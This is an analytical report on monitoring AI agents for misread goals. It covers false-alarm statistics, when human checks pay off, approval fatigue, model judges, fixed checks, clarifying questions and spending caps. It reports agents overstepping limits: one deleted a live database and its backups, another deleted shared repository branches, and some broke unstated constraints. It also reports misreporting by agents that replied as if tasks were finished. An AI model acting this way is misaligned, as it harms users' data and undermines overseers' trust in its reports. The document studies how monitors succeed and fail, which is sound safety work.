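A monitor of a continuing process has no fixed number of cases, so statisticians measure its false alarms by the average run length, which is the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing is wrong. ("Run" here means a stretch of observations, not an agent's attempt at a task.) The false-alarm rate per observation is one divided by this number, as *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains. Raising the alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones.

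Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the best trade that any method can achieve when false alarms are rare:

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / I

I is the average evidence each observation provides. For bell-curve data that shift by δ standard deviations, I is δ²/2. Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds a fixed amount to the delay instead of multiplying the delay by ten. The added delay is about 4.6 observations for a shift of one standard deviation and about 18 for a shift half that size.

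The next table applies this to a nightly agent job monitored with a CUSUM. The limits and the delay formula come from Bourazas's lecture notes, *Statistical Process Control* (2026). The cost increases are based on the same spread between runs as before, and each column uses the allowance k that works best for that increase.

| Average nights between false alarms | Delay if cost rises 18% | Delay if cost rises 40% | Delay if cost doubles |
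|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 nights | 5 nights | 2 nights |
| 200 | 19 nights | 7 nights | 3 nights |
| 1,000 | 31 nights | 10 nights | 3 nights |

One false alarm in 1,000 nights is hardly a nuisance for a single job, but a company with 10,000 such jobs would get about ten false alarms a day. If changes to the instructions caused two new misreadings a day, and each eventually raised an alarm, about one alarm in six would point to a real misreading.

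The delays in the table apply when the misreading is present from the first night. Halme and Koivunen found in a simulation that detection takes longest in this case, because the running sum starts at zero. If the misreading begins later, the sum may already be partway to the limit.

A CUSUM on the steps within one run has much more trouble with false alarms. If false alarms are 200 steps apart on average and the steps are independent, roughly 22% of healthy 50-step runs would raise one. Bourazas shows that a correlation of 0.5 between one observation and the next cuts the average from 200 to 38. Roughly 73% of healthy 50-step runs would then raise an alarm.

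An operator can also wait for a second alarm before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies of this general kind, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. If Dubey's rates applied to a nightly job with a 1% chance of being misread, alarms on two nights in a row would raise that chance to about 9%, assuming independent errors. If the job was misread, though, waiting for the second alarm would mean another night of wrong results.

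### When a check is worth the cost

Precision alone doesn't determine whether an alarm is worth answering. A person should check a run when:

probability of a misreading × harm the check would avoid > cost of the check

Suppose a check costs $10 and 1% of runs are misread. With Dubey's rates, an alarm raises the probability of a misreading to 3.1%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.6%. That gives three ranges:

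| Harm avoided by catching a misreading | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Less than about $320 | Check nothing |
| About $320 to $1,800 | Check the runs with alarms |
| More than about $1,800 | Check every run |

If catching a misreading prevents $1,000 of harm, checking every run costs the company $100,000 a day and prevents $100,000 of harm, so it gains nothing. Checking only the runs that raise alarms costs about $17,400 a day and prevents $54,000 of harm, a net gain of about $36,600, even though 97% of the alarms are false.

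A check often avoids only part of the harm from a misreading, because it may come too late or because somebody could have repaired the mistake anyway. Irreversible actions therefore justify the most checking, provided it happens before the agent acts.

Checking is clearly worthwhile when an agent could do what the PocketOS agent did, which was to delete a live database and its backups. If deleting the wrong database would cost $100,000, a $10 check is worth making whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in 10,000. An alarm that is right only once in 1,000 times would therefore be well worth answering.

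By the same rule, the company should check every such deletion unless mistakes are extremely rare. If it checks them all, it doesn't need an alarm. A weak alarm is most useful when people can't check everything. If reviewers have time for 200 checks a day and agents misread the goal in 1% of runs, random checks would find two misreadings a day, while checks on flagged runs would find about six.

The case for checking is stronger when unreviewed mistakes lead to further mistakes, as they do in the model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Under the simple rule, random reviews aren't worthwhile if the expected harm per action is less than the cost of a review. Under the paper's assumptions about how errors spread, reviewing about a fifth of actions is still worthwhile when the expected harm is around a third of the review cost, and reviewing almost all of them is worthwhile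 when it is 80%.

### How people respond to frequent prompts

The rule assumes that a person who checks a run notices what is wrong with it. Some evidence on this comes from coding agents, many of which ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's article on auto mode reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of these requests. Anthropic's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

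Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore tested 1,053 paid participants by replacing the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with its automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, and most of them approved a command that was meant to look dangerous.

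Some users stop reading approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. In 31, the request gave the user too little information to judge it, for example by naming a setup script without showing what the script would do.

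Approval can also reflect pressure to finish the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust and suggests that permission requests should show whether an action can be undone. Approval rates also leave out interruptions, another form of oversight. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

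Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of agents weakens the skills needed to supervise them. They describe a shortcut in which experienced developers assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. This shortcut can hide a misreading, because an agent that has built the wrong thing may have written tests that pass.

If reviewers tire, sending them more alarms can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer saw all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer saw only the 64% that an automatic check had rated riskiest, 42% got through. The benefit of showing fewer actions follows from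 the assumed fatigue, and nobody has fitted this fatigue curve to real reviewers. Anthropic's testers were far less reliable than Turan's simulated reviewer even at the start of a session.

If reviewers are inattentive, a check must prevent more harm to be worth its cost. Suppose a check costs $10 and an alarm has a 3% chance of pointing to a real misreading. If reviewers noticed only 13.6% of the misreadings they looked at, the harm avoided by catching one would have to exceed about $2,400, instead of $320, to justify the check. People may do better when they have more to go on than a single command. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

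## What does a resource alarm add to checking the work itself?

A plan describes what the agent intends to do, which may be why users reject plans so much more often than single commands. A resource alarm can show that a run used three times the usual number of tokens, but it doesn't describe what the agent was trying to do, so somebody still has to look at the work to find out why usage was high. An operator could instead check the work directly, or have the agent ask about the request before it starts.

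| Method | Cost and speed | Wrong-target misreadings it can catch | Over-scope misreadings it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource alarm | Almost free, during the run | Those where the wrong object takes more or less work | Those that add a lot of work |
| Spending cap | Almost free, during the run | None | None, but it limits the cost of large ones |
| Fixed checks | Almost free, during or after the run | Those where somebody has written down the right target | Those where somebody has listed the permitted actions |
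| Model judge | Seconds and thousands of tokens per run | Those where the request or its context identifies the target | Many, by comparing actions with the request |
| Question to the user | The user's time, usually before the work starts | Those where the agent asks about the right detail | Those where the agent asks how far to go |

### Model judges

Dubey's model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught every case of goal drift but only 55% of faults overall. There were only 21 drift cases, so its true detection rate for drift could plausibly be as low as 84%. The drifting agents had also started with the right goal, so the judge could compare their later steps with the original request. But when an agent misreads a vague request from the start, the judge has to interpret the same request.

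Some judges do better overall. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 of them on 931 runs by agents that operate phones. On three of its benchmarks, the best judge was right 88–95% of the time. A common mistake was reporting failure when the agent had succeeded but the change didn't show on the screen.

A judge also has to read the right part of the run. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk and planted single mistakes in correct runs, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the one in the correct run. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34–76% of these, depending on the type of mistake, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it wasn't detecting the mistakes. When the same model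 checked every step, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones.

The step-by-step judge did much worse on mistakes that nobody had planted. A real agent stopped too early in 13 of 60 runs, and the judge caught six. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and replied as though it had resolved the case. The judge was a small model with 14 billion parameters, so a current one would probably catch more. But *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that judges in general tend to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent finished the job.

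A judge's findings help only if someone acts on them. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering agent in everyday use. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in a batch of 100 conversations, while the automatic quality gate reported none. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125, but these notes had no effect on the gate, which reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests. A resource alarm could fail in the same way if nothing responds to it.

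Judging a finished run is quick. Mohammadi's judge took about ten seconds per run on a workstation. The judges in *MCAIR* (2026) took one to three seconds and used about 5,000 tokens to read a full run. *MCAIR*'s own detector reads the model's internal activity in less than 0.2 milliseconds, but it requires access to the model's internals.

A judge that reads a run once also becomes cheaper relative to the agent as runs get longer, because the agent rereads its history at every call. In the earlier token-counting example, a ten-call run uses 190,000 input tokens, and the judge would read about 30,000, or 16% as many. For a hundred-call run, the figure falls to 2%. The judge's cost relative to the agent's would be higher than these percentages, since caching makes the agent's rereading cheaper. A judge that reread the whole history after every step would use about as many tokens as the agent,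 so checking after every step is much more expensive than reading the run once at the end.

### Fixed checks

Software can also check a run without a language model. Dubey tried this on tasks in which the agent had to report a total. One check recalculated the total from the tool results the agent received, and caught 60% of failures. A second checked whether the agent had made every tool call the task required, and the two together caught 96%. Neither gave a false alarm in 63 healthy runs, whereas Dubey's statistical monitor gave 11 on the same runs. Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in this set, but they did nearly as well on 120 new runs, catching 93% of failures with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs.

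These checks catch arithmetic mistakes and skipped steps very well, but they don't establish what the user wanted. If an agent looks up the wrong quarter's complaints and counts them correctly, the total will match the tool results. The check on required calls would help only if its author had specified the dates. If the author also took "last quarter" to mean July to September, the check would pass the wrong summary and fail the right one. Every such check relies on its author's reading of the task, so it can't catch a misunderstanding that the author shares.

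Stricter rules can also flag agents for harmless differences. Mohammadi's eight original rules missed all 50 cases of one planted mistake, in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy. An added rule requiring a set sequence of steps caught all 50, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 real-agent runs that had passed the original rules.

### Asking before acting

Many misreadings come from ambiguity that an agent can remove by asking the user a question. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents ask and how much asking helps. They took tasks from three benchmarks, removed one or two pieces of information from each task, and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew the missing details. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

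| Type of task | Runs in which the agent asked | Tasks solved without the tool | Change with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using online tools (MCP-Atlas) | 50–97% | 39–47% | +21 to +32 points |
| Office work (TheAgentCompany) | 18–87% | 29–34% | +4 to +7 points |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 0–81% | 69–79% | −1 to +22 points |

The ranges cover five models on the first two benchmarks and four on the third. Claude Opus 4.5 could solve all of the original MCP-Atlas tasks. After the researchers removed information from the tasks, it solved 47% when it couldn't ask questions and 78% when it could. GPT-5.2 asked the most questions on all three benchmarks, but on MCP-Atlas it gained less than half as much per question as any other model. Some of its questions were evidently unnecessary.

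Agents also asked fewer questions when their instructions described the user as busy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs with a user described as waiting to help, but only 124 with one described as a busy executive. Its average score for partial progress improved by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. An agent told not to bother people will probably misread its goal more often.

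The benefit may be smaller for ordinary vague requests. Pu and colleagues made the main test set by deleting information, and a missing filename is fairly easy to notice. When they replaced details with phrases such as "the file", agents often made confident but wrong assumptions.

More recent agents still seldom ask for clarification. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four agent programs on 48 tasks, with parts of the instructions left vague or missing. In three of the programs, agents asked in 8.5–10.7% of runs on average, and in the fourth they asked in 26.6%. Nobody answered the questions, so the researchers estimated the benefit by replacing the result of each run that asked with the same agent's average result under full instructions. By this estimate, asking would have raised success by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear, but only about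 3 when the limits on permitted actions were unclear. Agents rarely asked about those limits. When the instructions left them out, agents finished about as many tasks as usual, but every finished run broke at least one of the missing limits.

Training can make agents ask questions more often. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was needed 84% of the time.

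Forcing an agent to ask questions is less effective. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had simulated users put web tasks into their own words. When GPT-6 Astra was required to ask at least one question before acting, its average completion score went from 43.4% to 42.1%. In the main experiment, with nine models, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. In about 60% of the cases where rewording lowered the score, the agent acted on a requirement the user had stated but still got it wrong, which no question at the start would have fixed.

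Users may not know what they have left out. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working with a web agent on 400 tasks. Some participants realised they had a preference, such as for a particular brand of toothpaste, only when they saw the agent go against it.

### Spending caps

A spending cap stops a run or an account at a fixed amount, which limits the damage but doesn't show what went wrong. If a job that normally costs three cents suddenly costs thirty, an alarm that compares spending with a baseline can detect the change, but a $1 cap won't. A cap also can't detect unusually low use.

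AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends separate limits for each reasoning cycle, task and day. The software should check these limits before each call and enforce them outside the agent's own loop, so that the agent can't bypass them. AWS also suggests slowing agents down as they approach a daily budget, and stopping only runs clearly out of control.

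AWS's separate guidance on anomaly alarms deals more with how to respond to them. AWS recommends written instructions for investigating each type of alarm. Spikes linked to a particular agent should go to the team that develops it, and general infrastructure problems to the operations team. AWS says this approach finds rising costs within minutes instead of days, but neither guide gives measurements of its effect.

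TokenOps, Microsoft's system for controlling the cost of agent runs, keeps one shared count of a run's spending, even when several agents work on it. An early version kept a separate count for each agent, so two agents sharing a $2 budget could spend $4 between them. Before each model call, TokenOps compares the run's spending with its budget. At about 80% of the budget, it tries to limit further spending, for example by switching to a cheaper model or telling the agent to answer with what it has. At the limit, it stops the run until a person allows it to continue.

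In 27 trials of TokenOps across two agent systems, the average cost of a run fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the share of runs that succeeded within the budget rose from 67% to 96%. Although the sample is small, this is good evidence that TokenOps controls spending, but it is not evidence about misread goals. Microsoft points out that a cost cap doesn't measure whether an answer is right, and that TokenOps doesn't stop runs for being wrong. If the agent has misread the request, switching it to a cheaper model lowers the cost of the run but doesn't correct the misreading.

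### What to do after an alarm

A sensible first response is to pause the run. This prevents further damage, and if the alarm is false, the agent can resume where it left off. Ending the run could lose useful work, so Microsoft treats this as a last resort.

The next step is to show the person what the agent thinks its goal is. The statement has to be specific, because "summarise last quarter's complaints" would repeat the ambiguity. If it says "summarise complaints received from 1 July to 30 September", the manager can spot the mistake at once.

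The person should also see what the agent has already changed. In the study by Li and colleagues, when the agent delivered its result, simulated users believed that 56% of 800 failed action tasks were done. After seeing what had changed on the website, they believed this of only 27%. Some of these tasks counted as failures only because the user had asked the agent to stop before the final step, so not all of the beliefs counted in the 56% were mistaken. Nobody appears to have tested whether real users notice a misread goal more often when an alarm prompts them to look.

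If something is wrong, the operator can roll the run back to an earlier step and try again. Dubey tested this on 55 failed runs that the fixed checks had flagged, returning each to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. A plain retry recovered 16% of them, and telling the agent which check had failed raised this to 45%. Retries with that information increased the success rate across all 120 runs from 52% to 73% without spoiling any correct run.

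A resource alarm can't help in the same way, because it doesn't identify a failed check. The nearest equivalent in Dubey's trial, a general instruction to recheck the work, recovered 36%, but its advantage over a plain retry was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of methods tested. Giving the agent the details of the error, often including the correct total, also recovered 36%. Naming the problem seems to be enough to make the agent redo the work properly.

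Dubey also ran a live test with 25 runs and five types of planted fault. A retry fixed four of the five goal-drift cases and none of the other types. With only five cases, the true success rate could be from about 28% to 99%. The result makes sense because a drifting agent had the right goal earlier in the run, and the rollback can return it to that point.

A misread run has no such point. The operator has to start over and clarify the request, since a retry with the same wording may produce the same misreading. Rolling back the conversation also doesn't undo what the agent has done elsewhere, such as wiping a database or sending an email, so somebody has to deal with that separately.

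### Is a cheap filter still worth having?

The main argument for resource alarms is that they can narrow which runs a model or a person should read. They take little compute, they don't require storing text, and operators need them anyway to catch agents stuck in loops.

The argument against resource alarms is that reading runs has become so cheap that filtering them first saves very little. In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 runs a day, 100 of them misread, Dubey's judge would find about 30 misreadings if it read only the 1,737 runs that the monitor flags, and 55 if it read all 10,000. At 5,000 tokens per run, the filter would save about 41 million tokens a day. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that is $41, or about $1.65 for each of the 25 misreadings that the company would miss by using the filter.

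The filter would also reduce false alarms, but a second, more careful reading by a model can do that too. For runs of a hundred calls, where the judge reads about 210,000 tokens, the saving rises to around $1,700 a day, or $69 for each extra misreading missed. But the agents' work on such runs would cost far more than the judge.

A true resource alarm, which can't read text, would probably miss more than this. Huang and colleagues provide indirect evidence on how much misreading a goal might change token use. Runs with full instructions used 106,900 tokens on average. Unclear goals raised the average by 12–19%, unclear or missing limits by 18–29%, and unclear context, such as which data source to use, by 55–69%. These averages include runs in which the agent struggled or stopped to ask, so they don't isolate misreadings. If misread runs used 69% more tokens, the alarm in the earlier threshold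 example would catch about 22% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If they used 29% more, it would catch about 6%.

Some serious misreadings barely affect resource use. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. The company's two-stage check might stop such a command before it runs, and Anthropic reports that the check matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

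Reading the work is the better default for finding misread goals, and a resource alarm is mainly useful when an operator can't read everything. Its advantage over a judge is that it doesn't interpret the request, so it can't share the agent's misunderstanding. If an agent and a judge both took "tidy the test data" to mean rebuilding the whole test system, the agent's hundred tool calls would still stand out.
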